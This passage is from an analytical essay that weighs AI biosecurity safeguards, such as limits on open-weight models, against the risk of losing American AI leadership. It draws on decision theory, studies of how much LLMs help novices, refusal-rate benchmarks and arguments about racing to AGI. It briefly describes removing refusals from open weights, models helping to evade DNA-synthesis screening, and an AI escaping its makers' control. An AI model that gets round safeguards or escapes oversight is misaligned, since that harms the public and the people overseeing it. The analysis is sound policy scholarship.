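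Munthe's other worry gives his paper its title. If a harm is bad enough, there seems to be no point at which a government should stop spending to avoid it, so the first catastrophe anyone thinks of would consume the whole budget, like a black hole. He concludes that a theory of precaution must limit what he calls the price of precaution. Weighing answers both of his worries better than a cut-off does. An unlikely catastrophe then counts for less than a likely one but still counts for something, and spending should stop when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

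### Finite losses can be weighed

Pascal's wager cannot work this way because its stakes are infinite. If heaven is infinitely good, even a tiny chance of it is infinitely valuable. Rendall repeats a joke by the philosopher Alan Hájek that going out for a hamburger instead of to church must then be infinitely valuable too, since you might still end up believing in God. When every option has infinite expected value, we can't rank them by expected value.

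Rendall argues that disasters on earth are different because even human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, so halving its probability halves the expected loss. He can therefore answer Manson by comparing the probabilities of the two catastrophes. Cutting emissions might conceivably leave humanity permanently poor, but continuing to emit is much more likely to do so, and he concludes that governments should cut emissions.

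Both losses in the AI dispute are finite. The pandemic in the earlier example would cost 150 trillion dollars, and Chinese dominance would be terrible but not infinitely bad. Rendall also reports the economist William Nordhaus's warning that if we treat such dangers as infinitely bad, it could be rational to start wars now to prevent barely visible shifts of power in the distant future. The leadership argument is about a shift of power, so anyone who says that any sacrifice is justified to prevent it should consider what else that would justify.

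Rendall also shows that a person can have good reason to act on a theory that is probably false. Suppose one adviser says that your house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning down this year, and another says 1 in 1,000. You think there is a 60% chance that the first adviser is right and a 40% chance that the second is. Insurance costs 200 dollars and would be worth 500,000 dollars to you after a fire. Its expected value is

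0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $500 = $230

Buying it makes sense, even though you would be wasting your money if the adviser you trust more is right. By the same reasoning, people may have good reason to support safeguards even if they think the sceptics are probably right about AI and pandemics, and to guard against China taking the lead even if they doubt that it will.

Buying insurance against one catastrophe does not make another more likely, but an AI safeguard may raise the chance of losing the lead, and as the earlier example showed, even a tiny rise can cancel the safeguard's whole benefit.

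Rendall's climate case also involves two catastrophes, but it is easier than the AI dispute. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet, so he can be confident about which of his two catastrophes is more likely. Both sides of the AI dispute have to forecast human behavior, such as how many groups will attempt an attack or how the Chinese government would use a lead.

### Refusing to trade a catastrophe for money

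Many defenders of precaution would object to Rendall's calculations because they allow a large enough economic benefit to justify some extra risk of mass death, and these defenders think no amount of money should do that. The philosopher Martin Peterson claimed in 2006 to have proved that precautionary rules of choice are incoherent. He started from a rule so weak that he thought every supporter of precaution would accept it. Under this rule, if two policies could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, a decision-maker should choose the other, provided the risks are not negligible. He showed that this rule contradicts three requirements of rational choice taken together.

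The most troublesome requirement is about trade-offs. If a policy makes a mildly bad result more likely and a good result less likely, Peterson assumes that some cut in the chance of a fatal result would exactly make up for this. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, replies that it's no surprise that people who believe in precaution contradict this assumption, because they start from the view that fatal outcomes are bad in a way that ordinary ones are not. He also points out that Peterson's framework requires decision-makers to list every possible outcome, which they often cannot do with a new technology.

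Peterson did not accept this, and in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) he maintained that he could answer each objection. Boyer-Kassem replied again in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), arguing that Peterson had not proved the principle incoherent, though he does not claim to have proved it coherent.

The AI dispute doesn't depend on who is right. If no amount of money can make up for a risk of catastrophe, the cost of a classifier doesn't matter. But that doesn't help us choose between a pandemic and Chinese dominance if both count as catastrophes. Even Peterson's weak rule would then require comparing how likely each policy is to end in disaster. Refusing to trade a risk of catastrophe for money gives a clear answer only if one of the losses is not a catastrophe. If falling behind China means a gradual economic decline, for example,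 the refusal favors safeguards against a pandemic. Each side therefore has a strong motive to describe the danger it warns about as a catastrophe and the other side's as an ordinary loss.

Boyer-Kassem's third objection is more useful in practice. Peterson's rule depends only on the most likely fatal outcome of each action. In Boyer-Kassem's example, to which I have added probabilities, there are two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. The first has a 10% chance of killing the repair team in one kind of accident. The second could kill them in any of five kinds of accident, each with a probability of 6%. Peterson's rule favors the second method because 6% is less than 10%, although the team's total chance of dying is 30%.

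People make the same mistake with AI when they weigh one frightening story against another. A published model could contribute to a pandemic through a lone attacker, a terrorist group or a state programme, and a restriction could weaken the American lead through delays, lost customers or departing researchers. A fair comparison adds up the risk from every route to both catastrophes under each policy.

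### When nobody knows the probabilities

This weighing needs probabilities, which may not exist. Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when people can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is. Keynes, who drew a similar distinction, gave a possible European war as an example. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) thinks AI may be another example, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10% and 60% as the chance that it will do horrific harm within fifty years.

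One response to unknown probabilities is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, since people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think they are equal. Assuming that two possible catastrophes must cancel is the same mistake, because not knowing which risk is larger doesn't mean they are equal.

Another response is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, defends it for cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, the decision-makers care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, the options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. Maximin suits the biological argument well if a pandemic is the only catastrophe, because a safeguard that prevents it does little harm by comparison.

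With two catastrophes, maximin usually gives no answer. Under a ban on open weights, the worst outcome is that China dominates and a pandemic happens anyway, because the attackers used a foreign model. If publication is legal, the worst outcome is also that both happen. The ban may make one catastrophe less likely and the other more likely, but maximin ignores likelihood, so the two policies tie.

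Sunstein warns that guarding against the worst case goes wrong when doing so is very costly, gives up large benefits or creates new uncertain risks. He still thinks officials can make progress without knowing the probabilities by asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by guarding against it. These questions favour cheap measures such as DNA screening, but they don't settle whether to ban open weights, because the two sides disagree about how much would be lost under a ban.

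At the end of his essay, Sunstein says that when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting is unwise, strong protective measures are reasonable, and if we take too many precautions, "so be it". That is sensible if excess precaution only wastes money. But supporters of the leadership argument believe that too much precaution could lead to another catastrophe, and assuming that it won't doesn't answer them.

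Sunstein also thinks complete ignorance is rare. Officials can often say that a probability lies within some range, and that may be enough to make a decision. If a regulation costs 100 million dollars and its benefits are between 150 million and 5 billion, it is worth adopting. The same test works with two equally bad catastrophes. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a pandemic by between 0.05 and 0.5 percentage points. If the safeguard raises the chance of losing the lead by at most 0.02 points, it reduces the total danger even on the most unfavourable estimates. If it might raise that chance by 0.3 points, the ranges overlap, and officials need better evidence.

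### What has to differ for one side to win

Both sides can claim that their worst case would be terrible, so the claim supports neither. Under the two-sided rule, the verdict depends on how the expected saving from fewer pandemics compares with the expected loss from weaker leadership. The table uses invented figures to show how the verdict changes, leaving out ordinary costs.

| Situation | Expected saving from fewer pandemics | Expected loss from weaker leadership | Result |
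|---|---|---|---|
| Both changes and both losses are equal | 0.1 points × $150 trillion = $150 billion | 0.1 points × $150 trillion = $150 billion | The catastrophes cancel |
| The safeguard probably has little effect on the lead | 0.1 points × $150 trillion = $150 billion | 0.02 points × $150 trillion = $30 billion | For the safeguard |
| Losing the lead is ten times as bad | 0.1 points × $150 trillion = $150 billion | 0.1 points × $1,500 trillion = $1.5 trillion | Against the safeguard |
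| The safeguard does not affect the lead at all | 0.05 points × $150 trillion = $75 billion | $0 | For the safeguard |

The two catastrophes cancel only in the top row, where the saving and the loss are exactly equal. Even then, the government should decide on ordinary costs and benefits, and so reject an expensive safeguard.

The bottom row is the most useful because governments can look for policies that belong there. Turner and Hartzell note that a "precautionary measure" can mean giving up an activity, making harm from it less likely, reducing the harm, or repairing the damage afterwards. Banning open weights means giving up an activity, which is the kind of measure where guarding against one catastrophe conflicts most with guarding against the other. Stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment would reduce the deaths in a pandemic without delaying any American model.

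### Why the size of a danger cannot settle a policy

A safeguard should be judged only by what it changes. If it has no effect on the race with China, it doesn't matter to the case for the safeguard whether losing the race would be a setback or the end of democracy. Similarly, heart disease kills many times more Americans than road accidents do, but that is no reason to oppose seat-belt laws, which don't affect heart disease.

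The total probability of a catastrophe limits how much a policy can reduce the risk. If the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is 0.1%, no safeguard can lower it by more than 0.1 percentage points. People who think a pandemic is fairly likely can therefore hope for more from safeguards than people who think it is nearly impossible. But this is only an upper limit, and a badly designed safeguard may reduce the risk by much less.

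The leadership argument, by contrast, is limited by how high the risk already is. If the United States has a 95% chance of losing its lead even without a safeguard, the safeguard can add at most 5 percentage points to that risk. Advocates who say the race is almost lost therefore weaken their own case against safeguards, unless they also believe that dropping the safeguards would help America recover. Their case is strongest if the race is close and the safeguard would cause a serious delay.

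The size of the danger doesn't show which policy to prefer. Two people may agree that Chinese dominance would be a disaster, yet one may want to publish American model weights so that the world builds on them, while the other wants to keep them secret so that China can't use them. Two people equally afraid of a pandemic may disagree about whether open models would help attackers more than vaccine developers. If they learned that the catastrophe would be twice as bad as they had thought, each would have twice as much reason to insist on their own policy, but they would be no closer to knowing who was right.

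## How much does AI, and open-weight AI in particular, raise the risk of a biological catastrophe?

Applying the two-sided rule requires an estimate of how much a safeguard changes the probability of a pandemic. That depends on how many people try to start one, how often they succeed, and how much an AI model raises either number. Researchers have run experiments on part of the success rate. Both camps rely on expert judgement for the rest.

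### Beginners in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run by Active Site, an American non-profit, in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so in that respect the participants using them resembled people using an open-weight model.

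Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They were given no instructions, so they had to find their own method and pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. Assessors who did not know which group a participant was in judged the results.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine finishers, the trial could detect only a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the chance of finishing to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

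The AI group did slightly better on other measures, including four of the five tasks and 21 of 22 intermediate steps. On one task, its members succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less trust than the preregistered main comparison. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

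The result surprised people who study these risks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report predictions by 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish. The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, predicting 40%.

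### What a trial of older models shows about newer ones

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report a joint analysis in which the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The analysts looked closely at the one task that the AI group completed less often than the internet group.

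Before the practical work on that task, participants had to choose the right components and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. The notebooks show that only 29 used a workable combination in the laboratory, and the transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice. Twelve of the 29 succeeded.

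If better models had given all 60 people a workable plan, and all 60 had been as skilled at the practical work as the 29 who had one, about 25 would have succeeded, double the actual number on this task. This is probably an overestimate, because people who recognised good advice may also have been more careful workers. Practical skill was also an obstacle, since 17 of the 29 who had a workable plan still failed.

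Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also cites evidence that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. So the trial is good evidence that AI gave beginners no large advantage in mid-2025, but weak evidence about late 2026. The forecasters were less worried. After learning the results, they expected only 7% of an AI group to finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may be right, although, as we'll see, forecasters in this field have also badly underestimated AI.

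### Why beginners do so much better on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as the laboratory results, appears to report the opposite finding. ("In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" means useful for both good and harm.) The 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, answered hard biology questions and did design work on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts without it.

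Part of the explanation is that laboratory work requires skills no chatbot can supply, such as handling materials, keeping them uncontaminated and noticing when something looks wrong. Tests also give partial credit, whereas someone who does only six of ten laboratory steps correctly usually ends up with no usable result.

Participants in on-screen tests can also copy the model's answers, so their scores partly measure the model's ability. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Many participants evidently ignored good advice or asked poor questions. In the laboratory, the model cannot do the task alone, and every misunderstanding wastes time and materials.

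The two studies are therefore compatible. AI greatly improves what a beginner can find out and plan, but in mid-2025 this did little to improve what a beginner could make. AI matters more for people who have laboratory skills but lack specialist knowledge, because a model would supply that knowledge. They may be the more dangerous group, and neither study tested them in a laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues' result also has weaknesses. The sample was small, participants knew whether they had AI, and some already had experience getting good answers from models. But almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information, even though most of the models came from companies with safeguards. So in mid-2025, an attacker did not need an open-weight model to get such answers.

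### How open-weight models score

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest comparison of open-weight models' biological knowledge. It compares Beam, an open-weight model that the American firm released in November 2026, with 12 others, including several Chinese ones, on tests that SecureBio wrote.

Open-weight models outscored experts on two biology tests. On a test of practical virology, experts scored 21%, Kimi K3 about 50%, Beam 52% and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 56%. On questions about dangerous human pathogens, a score of 31% beats the typical expert, and all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%. The company did not include closed models such as Claude, so its figures don't show how far open-weight models trail them.

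In two further tests, the models did design work on a computer. One measures whether a model can help someone get past DNA suppliers' screening. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46%, and Beam scored 28%. The test has only ten problems, nobody ordered any DNA, and other AI models marked the answers. Even so, the results give supporters of DNA screening a reason to keep improving it as models get better at evading it.

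A model that knows dangerous biology may still refuse to share it, and models differ widely in how often they refuse. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models in the spring and summer of 2026 on 398 requests that a model should refuse from an ordinary user and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, refused 5.6% of the dangerous requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. The most cautious open-weight model tested, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1%. When Reflection AI ran the same requests with different settings and graders, GPT-oss 120B refused 61.3%, so a gap of that size between results from different studies is weak evidence that one model is more cautious than another. Open-weight models also differ widely within a single study. In Reflection AI's run, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% and Beam 64.6%, but apart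 from GPT-oss 120B, no other open-weight model refused more than 36%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused almost a quarter of the harmless requests, mostly borderline ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 models, though they are closed, refused only about a tenth of the dangerous requests. But Google could improve its models after release. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous requests when Marshall and colleagues first tested it, and 73.5% when they tested it again on 2 July. A developer cannot update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

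An open-weight model's refusal rate describes how it behaves when nobody has tampered with it. As the first section explained, anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, so Beam's 64.6% refusal rate would slow a curious or careless user much more than a determined attacker. Marshall and colleagues also scored only whether a model answered, not whether the answer was right or useful. They call the result an upper bound on the information people can get.

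Attackers can also switch to a model that refuses less. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous requests, so Claude's strictness makes little difference to someone who can use DeepSeek instead, unless the permissive models are worse at biology. As closed models become stricter, a larger share of the remaining danger will come from capable models that anyone can download.

### A small trial with two open-weight models

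Reflection AI also recruited 20 participants without scientific training, gave ten of them Beam and ten Kimi K3, and allowed them five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. One expert marked the plans using a scoring scheme that several experts had helped design. Nobody carried out the plans. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56.

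The company concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but its evidence doesn't support that. The trial had no group with only the internet, so it cannot measure uplift, only compare the two models with each other. The company also treats the score of 56 as an outlier that makes the average unreliable, which is fair for comparing averages. But one successful attacker is enough to cause a pandemic, so the best result in a group matters more than the typical one. A sensible next step is to find out why one beginner in ten got much further than the rest, since ten people are too few to show whether it was luck.

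Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because similar open-weight models are already available. Looking at the marginal effect is a reasonable way to judge one release, but it can mislead if every company does it. Suppose each new model is 5% more helpful to attackers than the last. Each developer can honestly report that its own release changes almost nothing, yet after 15 releases the best available model is about twice as helpful as it was at the start.

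### What the experts' percentages mean

No experiment measures the probability of an attack, so people in this debate quote surveys. In one of these, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 researchers gave a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The survey asked about 24 kinds of risk late in 2025. In a scenario where governments and companies carry on as they are, respondents gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

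None of the survey's 24 categories is specific to biological weapons, which share one with cyberattacks and with chemical, nuclear and other weapons. The survey counts losses above 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe, as well as a million deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) left out the financial half of this definition when it reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions". According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the respondents came from all areas of AI risk, such as corporate governance and government safety institutes, so probably few of them have spent much time on how people make pathogens. The survey also has no separate question about open weights.

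In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated a much narrower risk, the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus.

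This survey does isolate biology, but it doesn't separate deliberate attacks from accidents. Parry and colleagues, who work on the institute's follow-up surveys, explain that "human-caused" includes accidents such as a laboratory leak. The experts thought that safeguards could bring the 1.25% back down to 0.4%, but those safeguards came as a package: closed weights for the most advanced models, protection against users who trick models into answering, and compulsory screening by DNA suppliers. The survey therefore can't show how much of the fall is due to closed weights. If screening accounts for most of it, a government could get most of the benefit without restricting open models.

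Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers imply that the yearly risk had already risen to 1.5%. Yet when the institute questioned the panel of 77 later that year, after models had passed the test, its median was again 0.3%. The panels were different, and the later one was asked about events causing either 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage, which should have raised its estimate. Perhaps experts had decided the test mattered less than they had thought. Either way, I would not use the 1.5% as a measure of today's risk.

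The later panel lowered its risk estimate only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%, after learning that AI had barely helped in the laboratory. Its members said they would raise it to 0.7% if a new trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. A quarter of them put the baseline risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold range. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a critical look at such surveys, finds the institute's sample much less biased than an earlier one of people already worried about human extinction, but the estimates are still guesses.

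GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar number by combining estimates of its components. It assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Eleven reviewers reached similar medians, all with great uncertainty. The estimate depends on the assumed 10-point increase. The Active Site trial's central result was a slight fall, and only the very top of its confidence interval allows a gain of about that size.

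### The sceptical case

Sceptics can accept all the test scores and still think the danger is small, because hardly anyone wants to kill at random on this scale. The surveys partly support them, since most of the experts' estimates are far below 1% a year. People who do want to kill this way also need money, equipment, materials and months of undetected work, none of which a model provides, even if its answers are perfect. Kathleen Vogel, a scholar who has written on AI and biological threat assessment, accepts that AI could become a concern for bioweapons but thinks the possibility "remains distant".

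SecureBio's staff think people take too much comfort from the practical difficulties. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, which many people have or could learn. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and cannot easily write down. The Active Site trial partly supports each side. Even with the materials provided and no need for secrecy, 94% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. But nine complete beginners succeeded, five of them without any AI.

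Nathan Paxton makes a different sceptical argument in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* (September 2026). Biological weapons are cheap and potentially devastating, but they are slow and unpredictable, so it isn't obvious why a government would want them. A government's interest depends on its wider strategy and what it believes its rivals intend. Paxton worries that if Americans keep describing AI as a power that could end humanity and that China must not have, Chinese leaders may come to suspect the worst of American intentions, including in biology. Governments' beliefs about AI could then matter more than the models' capabilities.

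Paxton's argument is about states, so it does little to settle whether a lone individual will attempt an attack. But it complicates the leadership argument. In the earlier arithmetic, a pandemic and the loss of the lead were separate dangers that a single policy might trade against each other. If Paxton is right, an openly declared race for dominance could make a biological weapons programme more attractive to states, and slowing down at home is not the only policy that affects both dangers.

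There is now some evidence about actual use. In September 2026 Anthropic published its first documented cases of misuse that could support the development of biological weapons, and Google reported one user who had tried to create a guide to making one. In one of Anthropic's cases, its classifiers let the user through because the research had a plausible peaceful purpose. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the five cases as scientists using Claude for worrying research. Trained people with laboratory careers are very different from the angry loner in Amodei's essay. Five cases cannot show how common either type is, because a company sees only the users of its own models. Paxton also points out that an observer can infer almost nothing about people's intent from their use of a biological tool. For models that people run on their own machines, nobody can keep even this incomplete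 count.

### How large an effect does the evidence allow?

To use these studies in the rule, we need to know how much AI adds to the yearly risk, what share of that addition a given policy would remove, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

Three estimates of the first quantity range from 0.06 to 1.2 percentage points. The lowest is the increase from multiplying GovAI's starting risk of 0.15% a year for lone attackers by the 1.4 from the laboratory trial. This assumes that an attack gets easier by the same ratio as a typical task in the trial. The middle estimate is the 0.4 points that Parry and colleagues' forecasters would add if a later trial found a fivefold uplift. The highest is implied by the experts who said 1.5%.

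No study estimates how much a limit on open weights would reduce the risk that AI adds. Some attackers would instead use closed models, Chinese models or copies they had already downloaded. Suppose, for illustration, that a limit removes a tenth of the added risk.

The size of the epidemic matters as much as its probability. GovAI's figures of 12,000 expected deaths a year from an extra 0.85 percentage points of risk imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. At 5 million dollars a life, that is a loss of 7 trillion dollars, compared with 150 trillion for the 30 million deaths in the earlier examples. Most of the probabilities in this section are for epidemics that kill 100,000 people or more, so combining them with 30 million deaths overstates the value of safeguards.

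| What AI adds to the yearly risk | A tenth of that | Yearly saving if 1.4 million die | Yearly saving if 30 million die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 points (trial result applied to GovAI's starting risk) | 0.006 points | $0.4 billion | $9 billion |
| 0.4 points (forecasters, if a later trial finds fivefold uplift) | 0.04 points | $2.8 billion | $60 billion |
| 1.2 points (experts, if AI matches top virologists) | 0.12 points | $8.4 billion | $180 billion |

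Only the 1.4 in the top row comes from an experiment, and its range includes no effect. The other figures in the table, including the tenth, are judgements. If attackers could replace every model that a limit kept off the market, the limit would not reduce the risk in any row. If a limit on open weights achieved as much as the experts' whole package of safeguards, it would remove 0.85 points a year, about seven times the largest figure in the second column.

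The evidence is consistent with AI adding anywhere from nothing to several tenths of a percentage point to the annual risk of a biological catastrophe. I think a limit on open weights alone would more likely reduce the risk by an amount in the lower part of that range. Leaving aside any effect on the American lead, a limit that cost $1 billion a year would pay for itself in five of the six cases in the table. A limit that cost $100 billion a year would do so only with both the highest risk estimate and the deadliest epidemic.

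## How bad would losing AI leadership be, and how close is it?

Experts have tried to estimate how likely an AI-assisted epidemic is and how many people it would kill. Advocates of the leadership argument seldom estimate how likely losing is or how bad it would be, partly because they use "losing" for outcomes that differ greatly in severity.

### Five meanings of losing

The mildest form of losing leadership is a lower rank on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), in March 2026 Anthropic led Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, with a score of 1,503. Alibaba, the highest-placed Chinese company, had 1,449. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so a 54-point gap means users would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. If the two companies changed places, Anthropic would lose some customers,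 but Americans would hardly be less safe.

A country can also lose AI leadership by having fewer users. Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, argues that China is pursuing mass adoption rather than control of the frontier, with models that are cheap enough and good enough to spread widely and reduce the profits of expensive American ones. America could then keep the best model and still lose most of the market, and the revenue and influence that come with it.

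A lasting economic gap would be more serious. The American economy produces about 30 trillion dollars a year, so a lost lead would have to make Americans 5% poorer for a century, or 20% poorer for 25 years, to match the 150-trillion-dollar pandemic in the earlier examples. Neither seems likely if American AI is only months behind China's. Some of the loss would also be a gain to others, since customers who switch to a Chinese model would still have one to use. The comparison is closer for the smaller pandemic implied by GovAI's figures, which would cost 7 trillion dollars. A 1% gap would match that in about 23 years.

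The harm from a military gap is harder to estimate. The gap might never matter, or it might decide a war that kills millions, so anyone who bases an argument on it has to say how likely such a war is.

The worst of the five losses would be subjection to a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. If living under such a power made life worse for each of the world's 8 billion people by the equivalent of only $1,000 a year, the loss would be $8 trillion a year and would exceed the loss from the pandemic in 19 years. The domination might last for centuries. This is the only one of the five that clearly matches a pandemic in scale, and it could be much worse.

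Sacks cited Kimi K3 as a sign that America could lose the AI race. The model is evidence about how Chinese AI ranks and what it costs, but concluding that America would be subjugated requires a further argument.

### Why the winner of a race may not dominate

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out that further argument more carefully than most people who believe it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most capable humans at every kind of mental work. A country races to AGI if its main aim in AI policy is to get there before anyone else, which means avoiding anything that slows its own developers and trying to slow its rivals. The case for doing so has four assumptions:

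1. Developers can build AGI, or something about as powerful, soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not has a decisive strategic advantage. AGI could do most human work and speed up technological progress, and a country far ahead in wealth and technology would be far ahead in military power too.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use it to dominate the world permanently, abolish free elections and control whole populations.
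4. Some other country is already racing or probably will.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that losing AI leadership is much less frightening if AGI does not give its owner a decisive advantage, because other nations could still resist together and might catch up. The catastrophic version of the leadership argument therefore depends on AGI giving a decisive advantage, which is the assumption they doubt.

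People who believe that AI leadership would be decisive tend to imagine a threshold above which AI lets its owner defeat anyone who has not crossed it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think progress may be smoother than that. If we number successive levels of capability, a country at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but it would not necessarily dominate one at level 29. The outcome would then depend on the size of the lead, and they give several reasons why a large lead is hard to get and keep.

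Catching up in AI may be easier than moving ahead. Each further improvement may take the leader more computing power and data than the last, while followers can train their models on the leader's answers. Followers can also steal from the leader. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop a determined operation by a major state. A country that feared imminent domination might even sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them. And an advantage in software does not quickly become an advantage in war if military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which factories still have to build.

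China would face these obstacles as much as the United States would. American spies could steal Chinese models, and American companies could learn from those models' answers. For now neither is necessary, because an American laboratory can download Kimi K3. A Chinese government that wanted to dominate the world through AI would first have to stop its companies from publishing their best models, and other countries would notice.

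Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that winning may be catastrophic for the winner. An AI system might escape its makers' control, a small group might seize the system and use it to rule, or a frightened rival might start a war before the winner could use its advantage. Racing makes these dangers worse because it leaves researchers less time to study each generation of models and take precautions. Some of the effort to prevent one catastrophe therefore makes others more likely, which reduces the benefit of staying ahead.

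In 2025 they thought the world was not yet racing, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many leading models. That is less convincing now. Slowing a rival is half of their definition of racing, and in November 2026 the United States extended its chip controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

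### How a short lead could grow

The best answer to the argument from smooth progress is that AI may soon speed up AI research itself. Suppose a laboratory's models reach a point where they make its research twice as fast in the next three months, four times as fast in the three months after that, then eight times, then sixteen. In that year it makes

3 × (2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 90 months

of progress at the old pace. A rival that started six months behind and follows the same path has made 3 × (2 + 4) = 18 months of progress. The gap has grown from six months' worth of ordinary progress to six years' worth, although neither side made a mistake and the rival is still only six months behind on the calendar.

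Both descriptions of the gap are true, and the dispute is partly about which matters. A commenter on Krishnan's essay, discussed below, argued that the laboratory whose progress accelerates fastest will eventually win, even if it started later. On this view the leader keeps its advantage only if it can "kick out the ladder", for example by buying up the chips its rivals need. A government with weapons and intelligence tools six years ahead of everyone else's could go further and try to disable its rivals' laboratories before they caught up.

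Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to making an AI lead decisive, because a country that can retaliate with them is very hard to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might weaken that protection by locating an enemy's missiles and submarines, or by guiding swarms of weapons that destroy launchers and command centres before anyone can respond. They mention this as a reason not to race, since a government that thought it was about to lose its deterrent would be tempted to strike first. But it is also their most concrete account of how a lead in AI could become decisive.

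Losing AI leadership would do lasting harm if it led to authoritarian control. Dictators today depend on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. A ruler whose AI did that work would not need their loyalty, so the usual ways such governments fall might no longer work. People might not recover from this as they do from pandemics.

One serious objection is that research also needs chips and slow experiments, so the doubling in my example might stop after a step or two. Another is that the faster AI improves itself, the harder it is for anyone to stay in control of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a country has a decisive advantage only if it still controls the system that provides it. Explosive progress might therefore produce a catastrophe with no winner, which would be a reason to fear the race itself more than losing it.

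### Electricity, stealth bombers and the bomb

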